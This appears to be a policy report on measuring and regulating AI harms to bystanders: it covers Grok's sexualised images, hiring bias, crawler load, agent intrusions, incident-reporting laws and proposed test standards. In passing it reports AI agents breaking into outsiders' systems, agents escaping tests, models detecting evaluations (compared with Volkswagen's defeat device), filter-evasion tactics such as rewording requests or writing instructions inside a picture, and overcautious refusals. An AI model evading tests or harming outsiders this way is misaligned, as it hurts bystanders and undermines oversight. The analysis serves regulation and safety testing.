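The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic data on how common and severe AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are is still limited. Grok's pictures are an exception, because Grok posted them publicly under its own name and researchers could sample them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI classifier to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December 2025. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, which implies 3.0 million in total. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show sexualised children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

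The sample is large enough that sampling error is small. The 95% margin on the total is about 30,000 images either way, and the range for images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Differences in definition affect the estimates much more. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days, or 41%, were sexualised. Its count was deliberately conservative and included only images of women, while the Center also counted images of men and children.

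Both numbers are for images, not victims. The Center did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, so its total includes pictures that people altered of themselves and pictures that were already revealing. One woman may also appear in hundreds of images. If each person appeared in ten on average, 3 million images would show 300,000 people. Both numbers leave out images that users made privately in Grok's separate app.

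The estimates are good enough to show that the problem was enormous. They could also support a limit, such as a maximum share of sexualised images in a monthly random sample, if the regulator first defined "sexualised". The missing baseline matters less here than with cars. Nobody knows how many such images the same users would have made with other tools, but since the acceptable number of sexual images of children is zero, a regulator does not need a baseline for those.

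Most "nudify" apps show each picture only to the user who asked for it, so outsiders cannot sample them. Only the company knows how many pictures it has made.

### False statements about people

Developers measure how often their models get facts about people wrong. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks for publicly known facts about named people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave made-up answers to 33% of the questions and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. Both models are out of date, but the test's design matters more here than the scores.

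PersonQA has a defined event and an exposure figure, the number of questions. But a wrong birthplace counts the same as a false accusation of murder, and the models answered without web search, which many chatbots now use. The people in the test also had to be well enough known for public facts about them to exist, which excludes people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer.

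In a better test, researchers would recruit ordinary volunteers, ask a chatbot the questions an employer or neighbour might ask about them, and count only false statements that could seriously damage a reputation. Serious accusations are probably rare, so, as with pedestrian deaths, even a large sample could leave their rate uncertain. If 10,000 answers contained no false accusation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a chatbot that answered a million such questions a day, that rate would mean up to 300 false accusations daily.

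Complaints are a poor measure of how often an AI product makes false statements about people, because most victims never see the answers. A developer could instead sample its real conversations, since it knows both the answers and how many there were. It would still have to find out what was true about each person, which for a private individual may mean asking them.

### Hiring

Job applicants are borderline bystanders, but discrimination in hiring is easier to measure than most harms to bystanders. The usual measure is a ratio of selection rates. If a screening tool passes 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated screening tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish these ratios.

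It takes many applicants to estimate the ratio of women's pass rate to men's precisely. If the tool screens 200 men and 200 women and passes 20 men and 16 women, the ratio is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 1.50, so women might be at a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage. With 20,000 of each and the same pass rates, the interval narrows to between 0.75 and 0.85.

Even a precise ratio does not show why the rates differ. The groups may have different qualifications, or the tool may penalise something that has nothing to do with the job. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the name on a CV. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) did this with three language models and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of statistical tests. That figure measures how often there was a bias, not its size.

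Hiring also has an unusually good measure of human bias to compare AI tools against. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent more than 80,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. An AI tool could be biased and still discriminate less than those employers did.

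The main gap is that few employers publish their audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for compliance with the New York law and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their tools.

### Crawlers

Web servers log every request, so the load from AI crawlers is easy to measure. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs that collected material for AI models. Bots made 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that are not stored close to readers and cost more to fetch.

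Search engines provide a baseline, since they also copy pages but send visitors in return. Cloudflare reported that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while Google's fetched about five. Cloudflare has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for blocking crawlers, and its method misses some visits that come through apps. However, the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures contained a large error.

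Some operators disguise their crawlers, so a site owner can measure the total load exactly and still not know whose crawler caused half of it.

### Agents

Of the recent harms, those that AI agents do to outsiders are the most poorly counted. The first missing figure is exposure, or how much the agents were used. Ten intrusions in a year would be alarming if agents had worked for a million hours, but much less so if they had worked for a billion. Developers could get this figure from their usage records, but they do not publish it in a form that can be matched to reported harms. There is also no settled unit of exposure. Hours make sense for an agent that browses continuously, while tasks or actions on other people's systems may be fairer for one that works in short bursts.

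AISI's test produced a rate, but the safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic could calculate a rate by dividing the number of incidents it found by the number of transcripts it searched, but it missed one intrusion at first, so even a company with complete logs may undercount. There is also no human baseline, because nobody records how often human contractors overload a stranger's server or enter the wrong network by mistake.

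Victims cannot supply the missing data, because they seldom know whose agent harmed them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

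Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the text to its model, the text appears in the hosting company's logs. The authorised body then asks the company to search a narrow period of those logs for the text and find the account. In their experiments, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. To trace operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such markers, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in information the agent needs for its task.

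The method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computer. It also requires someone to reach the agent while it is active or to plant the text in advance. Still, it would help individual victims and improve the count, because developers could report how many such requests they had confirmed.

For now, most public counts come from incident databases. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports that people submit, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that scans news articles automatically. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, up from 149 in 2023. The increase could be due to more dangerous AI, wider use or greater interest from journalists, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

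Databases of this kind also have no consistent unit. The Grok scandal, which produced millions of images, may count as one entry, the same as a single false answer about a politician. The databases help people discover new kinds of harm, as the first report of a fake kidnapping call did, but they cannot show how common a harm is or whether a rule has reduced it.

### Fraud and violence

Voice-cloning fraud and violence by chatbot users are identifiable events, and the police record many of them. But evidence linking the event to the AI product is missing, since victims of fake calls seldom have a recording that investigators could analyse.

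To measure a chatbot's effect on violence, researchers would have to estimate how much violence would have happened without it. If 100 million people used a chatbot that had no influence on violence, and they killed at a rate of 5 per 100,000 a year, they would still commit 5,000 killings a year. A list of killers who had used the chatbot therefore wouldn't show that it caused any of the killings. Researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, who are becoming hard to find, or heavy users with light ones. Comparing heavy and light users could also mislead, because mental illness may cause both heavy use and violence.

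### What companies have to report

Mandatory reports could replace press coverage as the source of these counts. Four existing or imminent rules show how far they would go.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Is harm to non-users covered? | Is exposure reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's general order | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, certain property damage, or any pedestrian or cyclist struck | Five days for the most serious; monthly for others | Yes, explicitly | No |
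| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Yes, because it covers any person | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, catastrophes, and some cases of models deceiving their developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only for the gravest harms | No |
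| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | Only for the gravest harms | No |

NHTSA's order is the best of the four for bystanders. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and, for example, a pedestrian was hit, whether or not the pedestrian was hurt. This prevents the company from deciding for itself which injuries to report.

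In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order to raise the threshold for reporting minor damage. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objects that the new version drops some reports and does little about companies that underreport. Teoh and colleagues welcome the higher threshold because reports of trivial scrapes had swamped the data. The change removes little information about harm to pedestrians, because companies must still report every time a vehicle hits one.

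The larger omission is exposure, meaning how much the vehicles are driven. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported in 2025 that NHTSA was considering a rule to require companies to report fleet numbers and miles driven. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting crash reports for another three years, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. According to Teoh and colleagues, there was still no national requirement to report mileage in July 2026. They want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to stop blacking out whole descriptions of crashes.

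Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers non-users well in principle, because an incident counts whoever the victim is, but it applies only to systems the Act lists as high-risk. Once the rules for those systems apply, a hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully could trigger a report. A general image generator is not on the list, and the Act leaves most safety rules for cars to separate vehicle law. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and this duty is more relevant to agents.

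The California and New York laws are designed for disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. None of the Grok images would have been reportable. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have qualified only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but the shorter deadline will not give the public a better count of ordinary intrusions, because neither law covers them.

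Adding exposure to these duties would add little burden for developers, who already bill many customers by usage and so know roughly how many images, tasks or hours they have supplied. They may regard the totals as trade secrets, but a regulator could receive them in confidence and publish only the rates.

### Harms that no count can capture

The shortage of data that makes pedestrian deaths hard to measure can't be overcome for very rare catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence, and the AI systems of the tenth year would hardly resemble those of the first. Collecting enough data would require several catastrophes. Regulators can count near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, but nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one disaster. Any estimate has to come from analysing how a disaster could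 happen, as it does for rocket launches.

Diffuse effects on public trust are hard to measure for other reasons. Suppose convincing fake videos make people doubt genuine ones. Surveys can track how much people trust the news, but there is no event to count. There is also no unexposed group for comparison, because people who never watch a fake video still know that such videos exist. Trust also changes with politics, wars and the conduct of the press. Even if a decline were measured perfectly, no one could tell how much of it each AI product caused.

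The table applies the five requirements to each harm.

| Harm | Defined event | Count | Exposure | Baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injuries | Yes | Mandatory reports | Miles, if the company publishes them | Human drivers, after adjustment | Easy |
| Robotaxi deaths | Yes | Mandatory reports | Too few miles so far | Human drivers | Easy |
| Sexualised images | Only if the regulator fixes a definition | Random samples of public posts | Images made; often secret | Unknown, but unnecessary for illegal images | Easy on X, hard elsewhere |
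| Voice-cloning fraud | Yes | Incomplete police reports | Known only to companies | Other telephone fraud | Rarely possible |
| Violence by users | Yes | Police records | Known only to companies | Similar non-users, who are hard to find | Influence hard to prove |
| False statements about people | Only if limited to serious falsehoods | Tests; complaints miss most cases | Known only to developers | None agreed | Easy once someone sees the answer |
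| Hiring discrimination | Yes, as a ratio | Employers' records | Applicants screened | Human recruiters | Easy for the employer |
| Crawler traffic | Yes | Server logs | Pages fetched | Search engines | Only if the crawler gives its real name |
| Harm by agents | Partly | Press reports and voluntary disclosures | Known only to developers | None | Often impossible for the victim |
| Covert filming | Partly | Almost none | Unknown | Phones and security cameras | Rarely possible |
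| Catastrophes | Yes | None so far | Too little experience | None | Depends on the case |
| Loss of public trust | No | Surveys | Nearly everyone | No unexposed group | Impossible |

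## Could AI products be held to a bystander safety standard?

An AI counterpart of the headform test would measure how often a product harms bystanders across a set of requests or tasks, and set a limit on that rate. Regulators could write such tests now for image generators and AI agents, and large developers could easily afford to run them. But nobody has yet shown that AI products with better scores harm fewer bystanders in actual use.

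| | Car bonnet | Image generator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Headform hits the bonnet at 35 km/h | Tester tries up to 20 times to undress a real person | Agent gets a task with a shortcut that would harm an outsider |
| Result | Head Injury Criterion | Share of testers who get a sexualised picture | Share of runs in which the agent harms the outsider |
| Limit | 1,000 over most of the area | 1% | 0.1% for serious harm, 1% for minor harm |

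The two AI limits are worked examples, and no regulator has adopted them.

### A standard for image generators

Reuters ran a simple test of this kind after X restricted Grok in January 2026. Nine reporters asked Grok to sexualise people in photographs. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Grok did so even when they warned that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. According to Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the results, products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests.

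These samples are large enough to show that Grok differs from its rivals, but too small to certify any rival as safe. A product that refused all 43 requests could still comply with up to 7% of such requests, at 95% confidence.

For a full standard, a laboratory could photograph 250 adult volunteers who agree to have the product alter their pictures. For each volunteer, ten testers would play users who want a sexualised picture of a colleague or neighbour. A tester would succeed if the product delivers a realistic picture of the volunteer naked, in a sexual act, or in underwear, swimwear or transparent clothes that the volunteer was not wearing.

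The definition has to include swimwear because Grok typically would not produce nudes but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Automatic graders could miss these pictures. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) describes a common method that counts a picture as exposed if a detector gives at least a 50% probability that it shows certain bare body parts. This method would not count most bikini pictures as exposed, so people would have to judge the results.

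Abusers often try again after a refusal, so each tester gets 20 attempts and can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking steps or write the instruction inside the picture. A limit on the share of individual requests that succeed would be misleading. If a product complied with 1% of requests and attempts were independent, a user with 20 attempts would have an 18% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, the product could comply with only about one request in 2,000. Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from each refusal, so the standard should count how many testers succeed.

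A regulator could reasonably start by requiring that at most 1% of testers succeed. If 100,000 people a month tried as hard as the testers to undress someone, up to 1,000 would still succeed, so the regulator should tighten the limit as products improve.

If no tester succeeds, 299 testers are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But a standard that allows no successes would reject a product with a true rate of 0.5% about 78% of the time. With 1,700 testers, the standard could allow up to ten successes and still show a rate below 1%, and the same product would pass about three times in four.

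Testers who use the same volunteer's photographs will tend to get similar results, which makes the sample less informative. If the correlation between their results is 0.05, having ten testers per volunteer multiplies the necessary sample by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 2,500 testers, so the example has 250 volunteers. The testers would send at most 50,000 requests, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed five cents per picture. Most of the expense would therefore be staff.

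Sexual images of children need a separate rule. A product should fail if it generates even one, although no sample can prove that the true rate is zero. A test that produced such an image would also create illegal material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for such testing where national law provides a defence.

### The cost in refused requests

A strict filter will also refuse legitimate requests, such as a swimwear shop's request to edit a picture of its own model. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a commercial image service refused to make Taylor Swift unrecognisable in a photograph, although the edit was meant to protect privacy.

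Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a month to edit pictures of people. Of these, 50,000 are abusive, 200,000 are legitimate but involve swimwear or nudity, and the rest are ordinary. A stricter filter blocks 99% of abusive requests instead of 95%, which prevents 2,000 more abusive pictures a month. It also refuses 20% of the legitimate swimwear and nudity requests instead of 5%, and 0.2% of the ordinary ones instead of 0.1%. That adds 39,750 mistaken refusals a month, or about 20 for each additional abusive picture prevented.

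These numbers are invented, but the trade would be worth making even at a much worse ratio. A refused user loses a few minutes or has to find another tool, while the woman in the picture may never get it off the internet.

The regulator should measure mistaken refusals but may not need to limit them. Users notice when a product refuses them and can switch to another, so developers already have a commercial reason to keep refusals low. With a sample of 400 legitimate requests, the regulator could estimate a refusal rate of 20% to within about four percentage points.

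### Existing tests of agents

Many safety tests for agents measure whether the agent will help a malicious user. AgentHarm, for example, has 176 harmful tasks in categories such as cybercrime and harassment, plus 176 benign ones that check whether the agent is still useful (*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, 2025). An agent could refuse every harmful task and still break into a stranger's server while carrying out an ordinary request from its user.

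AISI's set of 100 cybersecurity scenarios is the closest thing to a bystander test, because the user's task was legitimate and the potential victims were outsiders.

*ManagerBench* (2025) covers a wider range of decisions. Models choose between an option that serves a company's goal but harms people and a safer option that serves it less well. In control versions, only objects are at risk, so a model that still picks the safer option is too cautious. Many models chose the harmful option, and some of those that did not were too cautious. But the models only choose between written options, and those choices may not predict what an agent does when it discovers a shortcut by itself.

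*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on innocent tasks that can also cause a specified harm. Four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. In 58.2% of all cases they completed the task and also caused the harm, and the rate for individual agents ranged from 50.7% to 72.0%. The researchers built the situations to provoke harm and measured unintended harm in general, so these rates do not show how often agents harm outsiders in normal use.

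The headline score also leaves out cases in which the agent causes harm but fails at its task. That makes sense for studying the risks of successful agents, but a bystander whose files are deleted is harmed whether or not the agent completes its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* separately reports a harm rate regardless of task success, and a bystander standard should use that rate.

Sometimes an agent can recognise a harm only by combining two facts. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with everyday hazards such as allergies and dangers to children, where each fact looks harmless on its own. For example, an agent might order a peanut dish for a dinner guest whose allergy appears in a different app. The guest would be a bystander, and the user might not have known anything was wrong.

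Tests that are too tidy can also make agents look better than they are. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added four complications to ordinary tasks, such as a message from someone else contradicting the user and an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through. The average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The failures in this study mostly affect the user, but the results suggest that a bystander test also needs to include misleading messages, broken tools and interfering colleagues.

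### A standard for agents

Each task in the proposed standard has a slow, legitimate solution and a faster one that harms an outsider. A task on harm to systems could ask the agent to collect prices from a small shop's website, which it can do quickly only by overloading the server. A task on harm to data could leave a stranger's password where the agent will find it. In a task on harm to reputation, an agent told to improve a restaurant's ratings could post false reviews of the restaurant next door.

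The test would simulate the outsiders and the internet. The instructions would not mention the outsiders or warn the agent to leave them alone, since real users seldom think to do so. Afterwards, software would check what had happened to the outsider's server, files or reviews. Attempted harm would count as harm even if something in the simulation stopped it, because the agent should not score better just because a maintainer was vigilant.

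The limit depends on how often agents have opportunities to take harmful shortcuts. Suppose agents perform 10 million tasks a day and one task in 1,000 offers such a shortcut. If agents took 1% of these shortcuts, they would harm 100 bystanders a day. That might be tolerable if each harm were a few minutes of excess traffic, but not if the harms were break-ins, deleted data or false accusations. The standard therefore sets a limit of 0.1% for serious harms, which would mean 10 a day in this example.

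Showing that an agent meets the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 runs without a serious harm, or about 17,000 if the standard allows ten serious harms. Showing that it meets the 1% limit takes about 300 runs without a minor harm. At an assumed $5 per run, 3,000 runs would cost $15,000. Writing the scenarios would cost more, because the test needs many different ones. Running one scenario 30 times provides much less information than running 30 scenarios once each. A laboratory could write several hundred by hand and use software to vary the details, but it would then have to account for the similarity between variants, as with the repeated photographs.

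Most of the models in AISI's scenarios would fail the standard by a wide margin. Two models never attacked, but even 100 independent scenarios without an attack would show only that the true rate is below 3%. A regulator might therefore begin with a limit of 1% for all harms and announce when the stricter limit would take effect.

Agents can also be too careful, so each task would have a second version in which the fast solution is legitimate, for example because the shop has agreed to the heavy traffic. If the agent still refuses or stops to ask for permission, the test records an unnecessary interruption.

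If meeting the limit made an agent ask for confirmation in 2% of its 10 million daily tasks, and each answer took the user 30 seconds, users would spend about 1,667 hours a day answering. If this cut serious harms from 100 a day to 10, users would spend about 18.5 hours for each harm prevented. That is well worth it to prevent a break-in but far too long to prevent a slow web page, which is another reason to have two limits.

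### Would a better score mean fewer victims?

Image generators and agents have no equivalent of the Swedish studies of car scores and pedestrian injuries. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that few included any attempt to link scores to outcomes outside the test. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

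Their review also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that researchers have already defined, 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates, and 68% use a single exchange with the model. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish harms by severity. The two standards above avoid some of these faults by using repeated attempts and long tasks, but they would still miss a harm nobody had thought to include.

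Statistical practice is often poor too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a regulator could not defend a sales ban, since a failing product's score might differ from a passing one's only by chance.

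Some safety tests may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research showing that many safety scores correlate strongly with general capability. A stronger agent might therefore pass a bystander safety test because it finds the legitimate solution more easily, then harm outsiders on harder tasks where it can't find one. Testers could check for this by making the legitimate solution progressively harder and seeing whether the harm rate rises.

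Even an accurate rate does not show how many people a product harms, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model complies with a type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. The compliance rate for hateful or toxic requests was about twice as high, and these requests were almost three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high.

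A validation study for image generators is feasible. Researchers could score ten products on the undressing test, obtain random samples of what each product made for real users, and check whether those with better scores produced fewer sexualised pictures of real people. They could then repeat the comparison after a product changed its filter. For agents, they would need the number of confirmed harms per million tasks, which developers do not publish.

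Safety scores could be less closely linked to the number of victims for AI products than for cars. A softer bonnet protects whoever that car hits, but someone who wants a fake nude can switch from a strict product to a lax one. If every abuser switched, a standard that covered nine products out of ten would protect nobody. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes how people can make sexual images of real individuals with freely available models and add-ons from public websites.

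A safety standard for the most popular AI products should prevent many casual abuses, even if determined abusers go elsewhere. The Grok scandal suggests that convenience matters a great deal and that many people would not bother to find another tool. Undressing apps already existed in December 2025, yet Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures once users could get one by replying to a post.

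### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act protects bystanders in principle. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires providers (developers) to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This duty is not limited to risks to users, so a rejected job applicant counts as much as the employer who bought the screening tool. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, and the Act lets them choose the numbers.

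The high-risk list includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The possibility of misuse does not by itself put a general-purpose image generator or agent on the list. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. That duty concerns large-scale harm and does not limit how often an agent may damage a stranger's website.

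In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus law. The amendment delayed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. The delay therefore increases the number of exempt products. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027, for example, could avoid the duties for years.

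The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. A company that follows one can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law, so in practice the standards often determine what a vague duty means. The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

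The omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers products designed to make such images, and general products if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

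This is close to a performance standard with no numerical limit. Under the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider could demonstrate this with the 20-attempt test. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could specify a test and a limit.

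The ban on intimate pictures of adults has a large gap. It covers only pictures that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity and expressly excludes other partly nude pictures, so it would miss many of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious. The narrow definition protects swimwear shops and virtual fitting rooms, but the EU could have protected them by requiring proof of consent instead.

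The Act also does little about the person who requests the picture, because its duties for deployers don't cover purely personal use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Criminal law may still punish that person, but the Act relies mainly on the provider.

### American work on agents

The United States has no equivalent of Article 9. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced an initiative on voluntary standards for agents. It mainly covers security, identity, and ways for agents from different companies to work together.

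Parts of the announced programme would help bystanders indirectly. An agent that resists hijacking is harder to turn against strangers, and one with a verifiable identity is easier to trace. But an agent can be secure, identifiable and fully under its user's control and still overload someone's server to finish a task sooner. Preventing that would require a limit on the agent's behaviour, which the programme does not include.

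### Many uses, stale tests and industry committees

A regulator could write a test for each dangerous function, even though, as some critics argue, a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The undressing test would apply to products that edit photographs, and the agent test to products that act on the internet. Cars also have many uses, and the headform test covers only one type of collision.

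The objection is stronger against testing a model on its own. A model that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous when a deployer gives it a company's passwords or removes a safety filter. The standard should therefore apply to the complete product, and a deployer who adds tools or removes safeguards should have to repeat the test. This could be a real burden for small deployers, though developers could reduce it by testing common configurations themselves.

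Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) lists known problems with public benchmarks, including leaked questions and scores that have reached their maximum. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test but not similar ones.

The solution is to publish the procedure and the limit but keep the individual requests and scenarios secret, and to replace some of them every few months. Keeping the others the same from one version to the next would show whether scores rose because products improved or because the test became easier. This costs more than maintaining a headform, which stays the same for decades, and it requires a laboratory that developers cannot persuade to share the questions. Secrecy does not solve the harder problem of models that recognise tests by their style.

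The most serious objection is that industry will write the standards. Writing them takes years of unpaid committee meetings, and companies can afford to send experts. European law gives consumer organisations a role in standard-setting, but consumers are users, and their interests can conflict with those of bystanders. For example, a user wants an agent that finishes quickly and an image editor that seldom refuses.

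The omnibus makes this worse by tying adequate safeguards partly to the state of the art, which may be weak filters if that is what every company has. How many victims to accept is a political decision, so legislators or regulators should set the limit themselves and leave committees to work out how to measure it. They could also pay for people who have been harmed, such as women depicted in fake nudes and maintainers of free software, to take part. Yu and colleagues recommend involving affected communities because they may recognise harms that test designers have missed.

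## Would approval before release protect bystanders better?

Either an authority checks that a product meets a safety standard before sale (type approval), or the maker does (self-certification). There is little evidence that approval by itself protects bystanders better. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions during them, which suggests that measuring products in ordinary use matters more than who checks them before sale. AI testing has the same problem, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

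### The same car in Europe and America

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a new hatchback on both sides of the Atlantic. In Europe it must follow *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). The carmaker applies to the approval authority of one member state and supplies cars that are representative of the model. A laboratory designated by the authority tests them. Where a test allows a range of conditions, the laboratory can pick any value in the range, and it can demand access to the car's software. The authority also checks that the factory will keep building the car as approved. If the authority refuses approval, the carmaker can't apply for the same car in another member state.

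The authority must also refuse a car that meets every requirement if it finds that the car still presents a serious risk to safety. This could protect bystanders from dangers that no test covers, such as a very tall front, but an authority that refused a popular model on this ground would probably face opposition.

Checks continue after approval. The authority tests samples from the factory at least every three years, unless another rule sets a different interval. Each member state must also run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles it registered the year before, or 70 tests for 2.8 million registrations. The European Commission runs its own tests and may not use the laboratory that did the original tests. If production departs from the approved design, the authority can withdraw approval. The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, according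 to a summary by the European Parliament.

In the United States, a carmaker decides for itself that a car meets the safety standards, attaches a label saying so, and starts selling it. NHTSA later buys some models from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, the maker has to recall it and repair it for free.

If Europe and America had the same pedestrian-safety limit for bonnets, and a hatchback's hinges were too stiff to meet it, a European laboratory would probably find the fault before anyone bought the car. If the maker sold 10,000 a month in America and NHTSA found the fault after 18 months, 180,000 faulty cars would be on the road. If 70% of owners responded to the recall, 54,000 would remain unrepaired. The response might well be lower for a bonnet than for an airbag, because owners would be giving up a morning to protect strangers rather than themselves.

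But approval helps most with faults that are present from the start. If the maker switches to the stiffer hinge after approval without reporting it, and the factory is checked every three years, Europe could end up with 360,000 faulty cars, twice as many as in the American example.

### What the evidence can separate

Comparing pedestrian deaths in Europe and the United States does not show which procedure is better. Europe has limits for bonnets and the United States has none in force, so a difference in deaths could come from the limits, the procedure, or roads and driving habits.

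Carol Flannagan and colleagues (2015) compared how European and American cars performed in crashes, to inform trade talks. European models did better in frontal and side collisions, and American models did better in rollovers. Each side's certification procedure was the same for every type of crash, so procedure can't easily explain this mixed result. Differences between the two sets of standards explain it better. The study was also mainly about people inside the cars. No study seems to have compared injuries to bystanders under the same limit when only the certifier differed.

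### Volkswagen

American regulators had also approved the Volkswagen cars, though the case is sometimes told as a failure of European approval. The United States lets makers certify their own cars for crash safety, but a new model needs an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before sale. The EPA relied heavily on the makers' own test results.

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests. It used the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, because a car on rollers follows a fixed speed pattern and nobody steers it. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. About 11 million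 cars worldwide had the software.

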